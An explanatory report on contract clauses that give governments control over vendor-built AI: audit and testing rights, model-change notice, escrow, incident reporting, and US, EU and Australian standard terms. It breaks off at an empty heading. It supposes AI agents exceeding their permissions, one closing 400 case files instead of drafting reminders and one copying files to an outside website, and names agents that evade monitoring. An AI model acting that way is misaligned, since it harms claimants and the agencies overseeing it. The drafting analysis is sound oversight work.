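# Contract clauses that secure public control over vendor-built AI systems

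## How governments buy AI and what a contract can control

Governments buy most of their AI systems from companies. A ministry that wants a website chatbot or a tool to sort benefit claims seldom trains its own model. It signs a contract with a vendor, which here means any company that supplies all or part of an AI system. The public buyer is the ministry, agency, city or other public body that buys the system. The contract largely determines whether the public buyer can inspect the system, stop it, replace it or keep using it after the vendor has gone. Since early 2025, public authorities in the United States, the European Union and Australia have issued standard terms or purchasing rules that address these powers.

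The contract matters so much because the buyer rarely owns the AI system it uses. A city that buys a bus can open the engine, park the bus for a month or keep it running after the manufacturer fails, all without anyone's permission. A buyer of an AI system usually gets a licence to use something another company owns, or network access to a model on another company's computers.

A vendor can keep ownership of an AI system even when the government drafts the contract terms. The US General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of other federal agencies. The first version of its contract clause for AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), left the vendor as owner of the system and its base model. The government's licence was irrevocable but lasted only "for the duration of this contract", and officials could access the system only "through agreed-upon methods".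 The government would own whatever the vendor built specially for it, including models fine-tuned (trained further) for government work. Owning the fine-tuned adjustments is of little use, though, if they work only with a base model that the vendor can withdraw.

A vendor that owns an AI system can also attach conditions to its use. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense fell out with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reportedly because the department insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes". The administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. A federal appeals court has since backed the department's decision to remove Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. GSA's first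 draft would have addressed the same question by contract, barring the system from refusing a government request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". A buyer can nearly always stop using a system, but it has to negotiate what it may test beforehand and what it may take with it when it leaves.

A buyer's room to bargain depends on the product. *Contract clauses*, guidance from the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public procurement, separates off-the-shelf products from customised ones. For off-the-shelf products, it recommends a gap analysis, in which the buyer compares the vendor's standard licence with its own needs to find what is missing. The buyer has a real chance to write its requirements into the contract only when the system is customised. Many of the most capable models are off-the-shelf products, so a small public body may have to accept the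 vendor's terms or find another vendor.

### The supply chain

Several companies often stand between the public buyer and the model. The prime contractor signs the contract with the buyer and may be a consultancy, a software reseller or a specialist firm. The developer trained the underlying model and so produced its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. The weights and the code to run them make up the model. A cloud host owns the computers the model runs on. One company can fill more than one of these roles, and a developer that sells directly to an agency from its own data centres fills all three.

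Suppose an agency hires a consultancy to supply a tool that summarises case files. The consultancy builds the screens and prompts, rents space from a cloud company, and sends each file to a developer's model to be summarised. The agency usually has a contract only with the consultancy. If the agency later wants to know why the summaries have changed, the consultancy cannot hand over logs or model weights it never had. The developer may have the answer, but it has made no commitments to the agency.

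Drafters have struggled to name these companies. In its March 2026 draft, GSA used "Service Provider" for any entity that provides, operates or licenses an AI system without being a party to the contract, and made the prime contractor responsible for it. The June redraft covered developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including those outside the prime contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). In the final text, GSA dropped its definitions of those roles and referred instead to subcontractors that handle government data.

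The same difficulty appears in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The article on training data carries a drafting note with the assumption that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets. A developer selling its own system can have that access, but a consultancy that rents a general-purpose model from someone else generally doesn't.

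### Where the system runs and what the buyer holds

The buyer's practical position depends on who controls the computers and who has a copy of the weights. Three arrangements cover most purchases.

| Arrangement | What the public buyer holds | What stays with others |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted system | Login credentials, its own data, and any outputs and logs it has exported | The weights, the code, the computers and the timing of every update |
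| Buyer-hosted system under licence | A running copy of the system, and control over who reaches it and when it changes | Ownership of the model, and usually its training code and data |
| Open-weight model on the buyer's machines | A copy of the weights that it can keep | Usually the training code and data, and any additions the vendor has not handed over |

In a vendor-hosted system, the buyer sends text over a network to computers that the vendor or its cloud provider controls and receives an answer. Agencies often pay by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, describes an agreement that gives federal agencies 40% off token-based use of Claude models with no minimum purchase. This suits an agency that wants to start small, but the agency has no installed copy of the model, and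 the vendor can alter or retire it. GSA accepted this in its March draft, which required only that the contractor make a "reasonable effort" to offer 30 days of parallel access to a major new version, or 15 days for a minor one, before withdrawing the old model.

A buyer-hosted system runs in an environment where the public buyer controls access and updates, which may be a government data centre or an account with a cloud company. The Australian Government Solicitor's briefing *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) advises buyers to specify whether the system will sit on their own premises, in a public cloud, in a private cloud or in some mixture. The vendor still controls a "private" cloud if its engineers can install updates there at will. A buyer that does have control can refuse an update or cut the connection without anyone's permission. However, its legal right to run the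 copy may still end with the licence, and the vendor may have encrypted the weights or tied them to a key that expires.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so a buyer can download and store them. If the developer goes bankrupt, the buyer still has the file, and the public licence usually allows continued use. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that GSA's final clause distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, two terms that vendors tend to blur. An open-weight model has public parameters, but its training code and data stay private. A fully open model also has its architecture, code and data sets available for anyone to inspect. A buyer with only the weights can run and test the model but cannot retrace how the developer made it.

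Running an open-weight model also takes hardware and staff, which many public bodies would have to hire from a vendor. If that vendor runs the model on its own machines, the buyer's only advantage over other vendor-hosted systems is that it can get the same base model elsewhere. The public download doesn't include the vendor's fine-tuning, prompts or connections to agency databases. Security policy can also rule out an open-weight model. AGS points out that Australian Commonwealth bodies must remove from their systems all products of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models.

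### Five clauses

Five kinds of contract term give a government buyer most of its control over a vendor-built AI system. An audit right lets the buyer inspect records, test the system or have a third party do so. An incident notification clause requires the vendor to tell the buyer about a defined kind of failure or breach within a set time. A stop clause, often called a kill switch, lets the buyer suspend or shut down the system, or requires the vendor to do so. A termination assistance clause requires the vendor to help the buyer move to another system when the contract ends. Under an escrow clause, the vendor deposits code, model weights or other materials with a third party, who releases them to the buyer when a stated event (the "release condition") occurs, such as the vendor's insolvency.

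The value of these contract clauses depends on how the system is hosted. An agency that runs the system in its own data centre can shut it down itself, and needs a stop clause mainly to settle who pays for the interruption. An agency with an open-weight model doesn't need escrow for the base weights, though it may want it for everything the vendor built around them. When the vendor hosts the system, the agency relies on the vendor's promises for nearly all of its control.

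### The American texts

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) is the broadest American text. Vought issued this memorandum, known as M-25-22 and dated 3 April 2025, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. It instructs federal agencies on buying AI, so its requirements bind a vendor only once an agency writes them into a contract. It covers contracts that result from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts that agencies renew or extend after that date. Agencies must include terms that set out who owns what. Their procedures should also guard against lock-in, meaning dependence on one vendor that makes switching costly, and should keep the components needed to operate and monitor a system available for as long as the agency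 needs them.

The memorandum has large exceptions. It does not cover the intelligence agencies, AI in a national security system, or AI that a contractor happens to use in its own work. It also does not cover common commercial products with built-in AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, unless the AI is the main reason for buying the product.

The GSA AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is a contract term that GSA meant for its government-wide contracts, the standing agreements from which many agencies place orders. The law firm Alston & Bird names the Federal Supply Schedule and OASIS+ among them. The clause went through two public drafts, on 6 March and 17 June 2026 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The March draft applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The June draft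 applied only to large language models, which generate text in reply to a prompt, and only to contracts in which such a model processes government data. GSA published the June draft for comment without committing to a particular legal form.

US agencies normally change their procurement regulations through formal rulemaking, with a period for public comment. A class deviation lets an agency depart from those regulations for a whole category of contracts without first going through rulemaking. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, had already approved a series of these in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, which instructed contracting staff to follow the deviation text in place of the codified text. GSA added the AI clause to that series on 28 September 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026)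 explained that contracting officers could use the clause at once and decide for themselves whether to amend existing contracts. The clause took effect for new contracts on 19 October.

The clause stays in force until GSA rescinds it or codifies it as a rule, and GSA had set no date for the rulemaking when it issued the clause. Later GSA leaders could therefore drop it without a public process, although contracts that already contain it would keep it. GSA also planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule (or Federal Supply Schedule) in a 6 November update.

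The final GSA clause covers chatbots, assistants, agentic systems (which carry out tasks in several steps on their own) and document tools in which a language model is a material feature, provided that government data goes in or comes out. It does not apply where only the contractor uses the model, on its internal systems. Where it applies, it overrides conflicting vendor policies and click-through terms of service. The clause may cover an office suite with a built-in writing assistant even if OMB's memorandum, M-25-22, does not. Only the memorandum covers a face-recognition system or a statistical tool that scores fraud risk, if there is no language model in it.

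### The European, Australian and British texts

The EU's model contractual clauses, the MCC-AI, become binding only when the parties sign a contract that includes them. The supplier then owes the duties in them like any other contractual duty, from delivery until the agreement ends. The Commission prepared the clauses for a community of public buyers, calls them a working document that "does not reflect an official position", and leaves full responsibility with whoever uses them. One version, dated February 2025, covers high-risk systems, and a light version covers others. Both are schedules attached to a contract that deals separately with matters such as price.

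Australia's clauses are similar in status. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets digital purchasing policy for the Commonwealth government, published them on 17 March 2025 with legal support from the Australian Government Solicitor (AGS). One part covers sellers who use AI to provide a service, such as a consultant who drafts a report with it, and the other covers bespoke AI systems. Buyers select and adapt the clauses they need, whether or not they buy through the government's digital marketplace panel. Under the part on bespoke systems, the seller is expected to be responsible for most of the development and implementation, which suits a purpose-built tool better than a subscription to a general model. For off-the-shelf products, AGS offers the clauses only as a useful resource.

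The Model Services Contract, the UK government's standard services contract, is a complete template for many kinds of large and complex services. A buyer of AI has to fit the system into terms written for service providers in general. The British entry in the Open Contracting Partnership's list of model AI clauses comes from the Society for Computers and Law, an association of technology lawyers, rather than the government.

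### The timetable of the EU AI Act

Legislation will eventually cover some of what European buyers now have to write into contracts. The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include certain systems that help decide who gets access to education, jobs or essential public services, as well as remote biometric identification. The list covers many of the sensitive ways a public body might use AI.

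Those duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public services, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed both dates. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable that its research service updated on 21 October 2026. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The Act's first bans have been in force since February 2025, its chapter on general-purpose models since August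 2025, and most of its remaining rules since August 2026.

The high-risk duties will therefore begin partway through a four-year contract that a European buyer signs in December 2026. Until then, a buyer that wants the vendor to keep logs, manage risks and build in human oversight, as the Act will require, needs the MCC-AI or similar clauses. The wait may be longer for high-risk systems placed on the market before the duties begin. Article 111(2) of the Act sets a separate deadline for providers and deployers of such systems where public authorities are the intended users, and the data protection think tank FPF (2026) places it in August 2030.

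## Rights to audit and test the system

A vendor knows far more about its system than the buyer does, and the contract determines how much of that knowledge the buyer can get. An audit right may cover reading documents, inspecting logs, testing the running system, and examining the weights, code or training data. Vendors readily agree to some of these and resist others. If a contract grants only "a right to audit", the parties may later dispute which of these it includes.

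### Four kinds of access

Documents are the easiest form of access for a vendor to provide. They include manuals, risk assessments, records of the vendor's own tests and the system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities and known faults. A buyer can learn from them what the vendor designed the system for, which groups of people it tested the system on and which weaknesses it already knows about. But documents contain only what the vendor chose to write down, and they usually describe the standard product. A system card does not cover the changes an agency makes when it adds its own instructions and connects the model to its case files.

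Logs are the records a system produces as it runs, such as who asked what, which version of the model answered, and which files the system retrieved. Good logs let an agency reconstruct a decision months later, which is important when a citizen appeals. Logs cannot show what the system would have done with a different file, and they contain only the events that somebody decided to record. Whoever stores the logs may also be able to change them.

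Testing lets an agency check how the system behaves without relying on the vendor's description. The agency can submit old case files with known outcomes and count the errors, or change only the claimant's sex and see whether the answer changes. How much it learns depends on the number of cases. If 300 randomly chosen files produce no errors, the agency can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049). An office that handles 100,000 claims a year could therefore get nearly 1,000 of them wrong even after a test with no errors. Testing also finds only the kinds of fault that testers look for, and it seldom explains them.

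The right to examine the weights, code or training data gives the deepest access and is the hardest to negotiate. An expert can find a mistaken rule in a conventional program by reading its source code, but nobody can tell how a language model will treat a particular claim by reading its billions of weights. An expert who has the weights can still do things that a network connection doesn't allow, such as running the model without the vendor's filters, measuring its internal activity or retraining it to see whether a hidden ability appears. Training data can show that the developer left out a group of people or that the data included the test questions. A general-purpose model's training data is far too large to read, so the expert has to search it for something specific.

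### Houston and Horizon

The Houston Independent School District in Texas rated its teachers with a statistical system from the software company SAS. The system estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test scores, and teachers could lose their jobs over a low rating. SAS kept its formulas and code secret, even from the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores and had not hired anyone else to do so.

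In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith let one of the teachers' union's constitutional claims go to trial and rejected the others. The surviving claim was that the district had denied teachers due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state takes away a protected job. Teachers could not verify their scores, so an error in the data or the code could go unnoticed. The union's expert had seen much more of the code than any teacher could, and still failed to reproduce the scores. Smith did not order the vendor, SAS, to reveal its trade secrets. He reasoned that if a public body makes such weighty decisions with a secret algorithm and cannot give people a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets protected. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based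 on scores that nobody could verify.

The vendor's secrecy became a legal problem for the district because the district, not SAS, was the defendant, and it could not defend scores it had never had the right to examine.

The British government owns the Post Office, but Fujitsu ran Horizon, the accounting software in Post Office branches, and held the full record of every transaction. When a branch's accounts showed a shortfall, the Post Office had to ask Fujitsu to extract the record, and its contract covered only a limited number of extractions a year. In many cases the Post Office did not obtain the record before prosecuting the person who ran the branch. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose evidence about Horizon's reliability.

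In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the branch's knowledge. Even if the Post Office had used its contract more fully, it would still have relied on Fujitsu for evidence that might have exposed Fujitsu's own errors. A buyer can reduce that dependence by having the system copy its logs, as each event happens, to storage that the buyer controls. The buyer should also avoid per-request charges and limits on the number of requests, because they discourage its own staff from investigating.

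### What the standard texts grant

The American and European texts grant different combinations of access.

| Access | M-25-22 | GSA AI clause | MCC-AI, high-risk version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The contract must describe the vendor's test procedures | Evidence of compliance, including statements from subcontractors | Technical documentation at delivery; proof of compliance on request |
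| Logs | No specific right | Summaries of the steps the system records | Handover at the end of the contract; real-time access is optional |
| Tests | Regular evaluation with the agency's own data | Automated government benchmarks on the system in use | An audit each year or after a substantial modification |
| Weights, code or training data | Rights to code and models made under the contract, as one possible protection against lock-in | No inspection right in the March 2026 draft | Data sets on request unless the parties exclude them; source code is optional |

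M-25-22 requires agencies to test the systems vendors offer, as far as practicable, before signing a contract. Agencies should also consider building a test environment on their own networks. The contract must let the agency regularly evaluate the system's performance, risks and effectiveness, for example every quarter or twice a year. The vendor must provide the necessary access and time.

The agency must run these independent evaluations on data it has defined itself. The data should resemble the real workload as closely as possible and be hidden from the vendor. A vendor that has seen the test data can tune its system to it, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the system will handle new claims.

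This secrecy is hard to keep when the vendor hosts the system, because the agency has to send every test question to the vendor's computers. The agency then relies partly on a legal promise. M-25-22 directs agencies to prohibit vendors from training commercially available AI on non-public agency data without consent, and GSA's March draft counted the government's benchmarks as government data that vendors could not use for training. The agency can also protect itself by keeping the correct answers on its own machines and using some new cases in every round of testing.

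The memorandum permits a weaker arrangement in which the vendor does the testing. The agency must then supervise closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. This may suit a small agency without specialists, but it loses much of the benefit of testing on data the vendor has never seen. M-25-22 does not set a pass mark. Vought recommends a quality assurance surveillance plan, a standard American procurement document that sets out what an agency will measure and how, and warns that government staff should expect to monitor AI more actively than they are used to.

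The final GSA AI clause lets the government run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, according to Will. The technology writer Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the tests apply to the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users. A test on a separate demonstration copy would miss the vendor's filters, hidden instructions and document search, which can change the answers as much as the model does.

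GSA's March draft required the vendor to provide tools and interfaces for automated testing of the production system. The final text only requires the vendor to make best efforts to do so. An agency can find out what testing access the vendor provides in practice by running its benchmark during the pilot, while it can still choose another vendor.

The clause also covers the steps a system may take between a question and its answer, such as searching several databases, passing the question to a different model and calling other software. The March draft required a summary of those steps for every system that takes them, with reasons for each choice of model and links to the sources. The narrower final version requires the vendor to summarize intermediate actions, choices of model, retrieved sources and access by human reviewers, but only as far as the system performs and records them. Agencies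 get the summary through a documented interface that includes an administrative audit trail. If the feature does not exist when the agency signs, the vendor may develop it on a best-efforts basis and offer an interim method.

As Zava points out, GSA states in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The caution is justified, because an official who reviews a refused benefit claim can learn from the summary that the system retrieved an out-of-date regulation, but not why the model gave that regulation more weight than the claimant's letter.

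The vendor's duty to supply documents is the weakest part of GSA's package. The March version required vendors to produce, on request, "existing commercial documentation" sufficient to show compliance, including test methods, known biases and whatever the agency needed for an impact assessment. Vendors did not have to write anything new. The June draft then exempted trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, vendors demonstrate compliance with the final clause through the terms in their subcontracts, signed statements from subcontractors and records of their own due diligence. A signed statement lets the agency hold someone responsible later, but it does not replace an inspection.

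Under article 20 of the European Commission's model contractual clauses for high-risk AI (MCC-AI), the supplier must provide all the information the buyer requires, explain its risk management, make staff available for interviews and admit the auditor to its premises. The buyer may audit once per calendar year or in relation to any substantial modification, and may appoint an independent auditor. If the audit finds a breach, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The buyer may also publish the audit's conclusions.

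Audits on these terms can be expensive. The buyer pays its own auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, though it owes the supplier nothing if the audit reveals a breach. The supplier may not suspend its work over a dispute about the fee. A city that wants to use the article needs to budget for audits from the start.

An audit also requires a standard to check the system against. The auditor checks whether the supplier has kept to the clauses, but much of the detail belongs in annexes that the parties fill in, including one for the required level of accuracy. If that annex stays blank, the auditor can report that a fraud detector wrongly flags 6% of honest claimants, but has no agreed figure to compare that with.

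The European clauses have strong documentation requirements. At delivery, the supplier must hand over technical documentation that would let a third party assess compliance. It must describe any pre-trained systems from other companies, their licences and the supplier's changes to them, and include test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. A buyer that hires a consultancy can therefore at least find out whose model it is using.

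Some other kinds of access apply only if the buyer chooses them. Real-time access to logs is optional, and the supplier must keep only the logs under its control, which may exclude the developer's. Access to source code is part of an optional article on explaining individual decisions. The supplier must, however, hand over its training data sets on request unless the parties exclude them in an annex. This is realistic for a small purpose-built model, but a consultancy that rents its model will have to use the exclusion.

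These terms are not limited to high-risk systems, so a buyer of a lower-risk tool can ask for the same article in its contract, perhaps with less frequent audits.

### When the model changes

An audit covers only the version of the system that the auditor tested. The developer of a vendor-hosted model can change it overnight, and the agency's staff may notice only that the answers have become shorter or that more claims are failing. Unless the agency has some control over changes, a right to test once a year leaves it uninformed about the current version for most of the year.

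Under the final GSA clause, the vendor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes output more biased, weakens the safety guardrails or makes answers worse or less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and the harm it found. The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, as Zava notes, so the agency may hear about it after its staff have used the altered system for weeks. The duty also depends on the vendor recognising that a change has made the system worse, and a version that most customers prefer could still disrupt an agency whose software expects answers in the old format.

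Requirements for advance notice are harder to find. M-25-22 asks agencies only to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. In its March draft, GSA proposed requiring 30 days' notice before the vendor added another AI provider or materially changed an existing one. An agency with sensitive work could ask for the same notice before any change to the base model, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

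Side-by-side access to the old and new models gives the agency time to test the new one before losing the old one. GSA's March draft set the access period at 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. The June draft kept those periods, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, as did the final text, according to Zava. The vendor still promises only reasonable efforts to provide this access.

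The agency should use this time to run both models on the same files and compare the results file by file, because two models with the same overall accuracy can fail on different files. If each model handles 960 out of 1,000 test files correctly, the new one may still fail on 30 that the old one got right, and those 30 may come mostly from claimants who write in poor English. Zava also recommends comparing speed and the cost of each completed task, and warns that the window is "just a countdown" for a buyer without its own tests.

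The 30-day period does not apply when another company controls the model's retirement. The prime contractor must then only notify the agency within five business days of learning about the retirement, and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. Many agencies buy through a consultancy or reseller, so this exception will often apply, and those agencies will depend mainly on the developer's own retirement policy.

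Developers' policies can give agencies enough notice before a model is retired. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told customers that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 models on 30 November, and recommended a replacement. A prime contractor that took the full five business days to pass this on would have left its agency 54 days. But another developer might give less notice, and the agency has no contract with either developer. Agencies can also lose testing tools. Zava found that OpenAI had scheduled its Evals service, which customers used to test models, to shut down on 30 November too.

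Even with a full 30 days, the agency cannot veto the new model. If it finds that the new model is worse, it can suspend its use of the system, but it can keep the old version only if it has a right to roll back. M-25-22 encourages but does not oblige agencies to require vendors either to meet performance standards before they deploy a new version or to restore the previous version if the new one falls short.

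Roll-back also depends on somebody keeping the old model. An agency that hosts the system itself can store the previous version and restart it, but if the vendor hosts the system, the old version has to stay on the vendor's machines. A consultancy cannot promise that on a developer's behalf. The contract can name the dated version the agency has accepted and require the vendor to keep it running until the agency accepts another. A developer will want a time limit, since old models occupy expensive computers and may contain security flaws.

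The MCC-AI define a substantial modification as a change that the supplier did not foresee in its original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's intended purpose. After such a change, the supplier must update the documentation and repeat the assessment, and the buyer has grounds for another audit. But the supplier usually knows about a change first and decides whether it qualifies. The parties could prevent most arguments by agreeing that a new base model always counts as a substantial modification.

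### Trade secrets and security

Vendors have good reasons to limit what they show. A company can lose legal protection for a trade secret once the secret is disclosed, and public bodies must answer freedom of information requests. Auditors may later work for competitors. GSA's March draft promised confidentiality for vendors' documents "absent specific legal requirements", but that exception would not reassure a company worried about legally required disclosure.

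The security objection is at least as serious for model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Each inspection account gives attackers another way in, and a detailed report on a system's weaknesses would help them. On shared computers, an auditor might also see other customers' data.

These arguments apply much less to testing, because the agency already has access to the system, and its questions and the system's answers do not reveal the weights or the code. Testing can still expose weaknesses that the agency should keep confidential until the vendor has fixed them. A vendor that refuses all testing on trade secrecy grounds is asking the agency to accept the same position Houston was in.

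An expert can inspect code and weights in a confidential room at the vendor's premises, using a computer with no outside connection, and leave with notes but no copies. Litigants in American software disputes often inspect source code this way. The expert's experience in the Houston case shows that seeing the code is not enough to reproduce a result. The room also needs the input data, the exact version of the system and enough computing power to run it, and the contract should list all of these.

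A third-party auditor can examine secrets that the buyer never sees and report only the conclusions. The MCC-AI suit this arrangement because the buyer appoints and pays the auditor and may publish the conclusions but not the material behind them. If the vendor appoints the auditor, the buyer should at least approve the choice of auditor and the questions, because an auditor who depends on the vendor for future work has a reason to be lenient.

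Customers can also pool their audits. A developer with 200 public customers cannot reasonably receive 200 inspection teams a year, and most cities could not pay for one. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on outsourcing arrangements* (2019) already allow banks to share an audit with other customers of the same supplier or to use certificates and reports that the supplier provides. For critical functions, banks should not rely on the certificates and reports alone over time, and they must keep the right to do their own audit. Public buyers could similarly pool audits of the developer's security and base model, while each agency tests its own configuration.

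### Assessors inside the developers

Two developers have recently given outsiders more access than any public buyer could negotiate alone. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

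OpenAI followed in mid-November, making agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study the inner workings of models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, as it explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

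These assessors are only partly comparable to bank examiners, who work for a public authority and whom banks must admit by law. The developers chose the assessors and agreed to the terms of their access. METR can publish bad news about Anthropic without facing a veto, which gives it some protection against pressure. At OpenAI, a delay may matter more to a public buyer than a redaction, since an agency could sign or renew a contract before a critical report is published.

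Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so auditors who start on time will begin before the standards are due. An auditor normally reports to the client that hired it, so customers may see only what the companies pass on. The value of these audits to a public buyer will depend heavily on whether the companies let the auditors publish.

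A public buyer can use such reports as evidence about a developer, much as it would use a credit rating, but would be unwise to treat them as an audit of its own system. An assessor inside Anthropic or OpenAI can investigate how the developer trains and monitors its models, which an agency could hardly do itself. But that assessor has no reason to examine the prompts a consultancy wrote for one agency, or to check whether the resulting tool leaves medical evidence out of its summaries.

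The buyer may also have no claim against an assessor who makes a mistake. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to outside investors who had relied on the audited accounts. A British agency that relied on an assessor's published report could have the same problem, unless the assessor had agreed in writing that the agency could rely on it.

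A contract can make the reports more useful by requiring the vendor to send the agency every outside assessment of the model it supplies and, where possible, to let cleared officials read the redacted passages. It can also require the vendor to tell the agency promptly if an assessor leaves or loses access. A developer that sells directly to the agency can accept these terms, but a reseller can pass on only what the developer agrees to give it.

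## Duties to report incidents

When a vendor-hosted system fails between audits, the buyer learns about it from its own staff, from the public or, if an incident notification clause works, from the vendor. A short notification deadline, which negotiators often concentrate on, does little unless the contract also specifies which events must be reported, when the deadline starts to run, who receives the notice and what it must contain.

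### What counts as an incident

GSA's March 2026 draft borrowed its definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the law on the security of federal agencies' computers. The Act defines an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises or is about to jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. An event also counts if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies or procedures, or an acceptable use policy.

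This definition suits stolen passwords, leaked files and servers that attackers have taken offline. It is harder to apply when an AI system misuses permissions it legitimately holds. Suppose a benefits agency gives an agent permission to read and edit case files and asks it to draft reminders to claimants with overdue papers. The agent closes 400 of the files instead. The agency can argue that the agent damaged the integrity of its records without authority, because nobody told it to close anything. The vendor can reply that the agency gave the agent's account the power to close files. An acceptable use policy might settle the dispute, but only if the agency wrote it to cover agents as well as employees.

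The definition may therefore cover an agent that exceeds its instructions, but the agency would have to argue for that reading when it most needs information. The definition is less likely to cover a model that starts rejecting valid claims, since the model gives bad answers without touching anything it shouldn't. The vendor might owe a notice under GSA's separate seven-day rule on harmful changes, but only if a change to the service caused the errors. A fault present from the first day triggers neither duty. GSA's March draft included a channel for operational concerns not classified as incidents, but it was for reports from the agency to the vendor.

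The later texts added another reason to report. Under the June draft, the prime contractor had 72 hours to report any known failure by a company in its supply chain to follow the clause, according to Letson and colleagues. The final version requires the contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a "material violation of the clause", according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This could cover some misbehaviour that involves no break-in. For example, both drafts barred vendors from moving government data outside authorised services, so an agent that copied case files to an outside website would probably put its vendor in breach even if it used a valid password. The agent that closed 400 files might not put its vendor in breach, because the clause is mainly about protecting data and keeping output unbiased.

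An agency can avoid disputes over what counts as an incident by defining the term in the contract. It could require notice whenever the system acts outside its written task or permissions, switches off or evades monitoring, or makes a defined kind of error more often than an agreed rate, whether or not anyone has breached security. The agreed rate is necessary because all AI systems make mistakes. If a system takes 2,000 decisions a day and gets 1% wrong, a duty to report every error would produce 20 notices a day, and the agency's staff would soon stop reading them.

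### What starts the clock

A 72-hour reporting deadline can run from at least four different moments. Suppose a fault begins on 1 March, a support engineer notices odd results on 8 March, the vendor's team finds the fault on 10 March, and an investigation confirms the cause on 24 March. If the clock starts when the fault occurs, the notice is due on 4 March, before anyone knows of a problem. If it starts on suspicion, the notice is due on 11 March. The notice is due on 13 March if the clock starts on discovery, and on 27 March if it starts on confirmation.

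Few vendors will accept a reporting deadline that runs from the incident itself, since they could break the contract without knowing it. A deadline that runs from confirmation is worst for the buyer because the vendor controls how quickly it investigates. Under GSA's March wording, "discovery of any confirmed or suspected incident", the deadline in this example would run from 8 March, when the engineer first had grounds for suspicion.

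Vendors object that early notices will often be false alarms, and some will be. GSA's draft addressed this by requiring the details only "to the extent known at the time", so a vendor can send a short warning on the third day and correct it later. The agency can then check its own records or pause the riskiest uses while the investigation continues.

The contract also has to specify whose discovery of an incident starts the reporting period. GSA's March draft placed the duty on "the Contractor or Service Provider", so a developer's discovery could start the period even though the developer had not signed the contract. Without such wording, each company may wait for its supplier to report. If a developer, a cloud host and a prime contractor each have 72 hours to tell the next party, and each takes the full 72 hours, the agency learns of the incident nine days after the developer does.

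### Where the notice goes and what it contains

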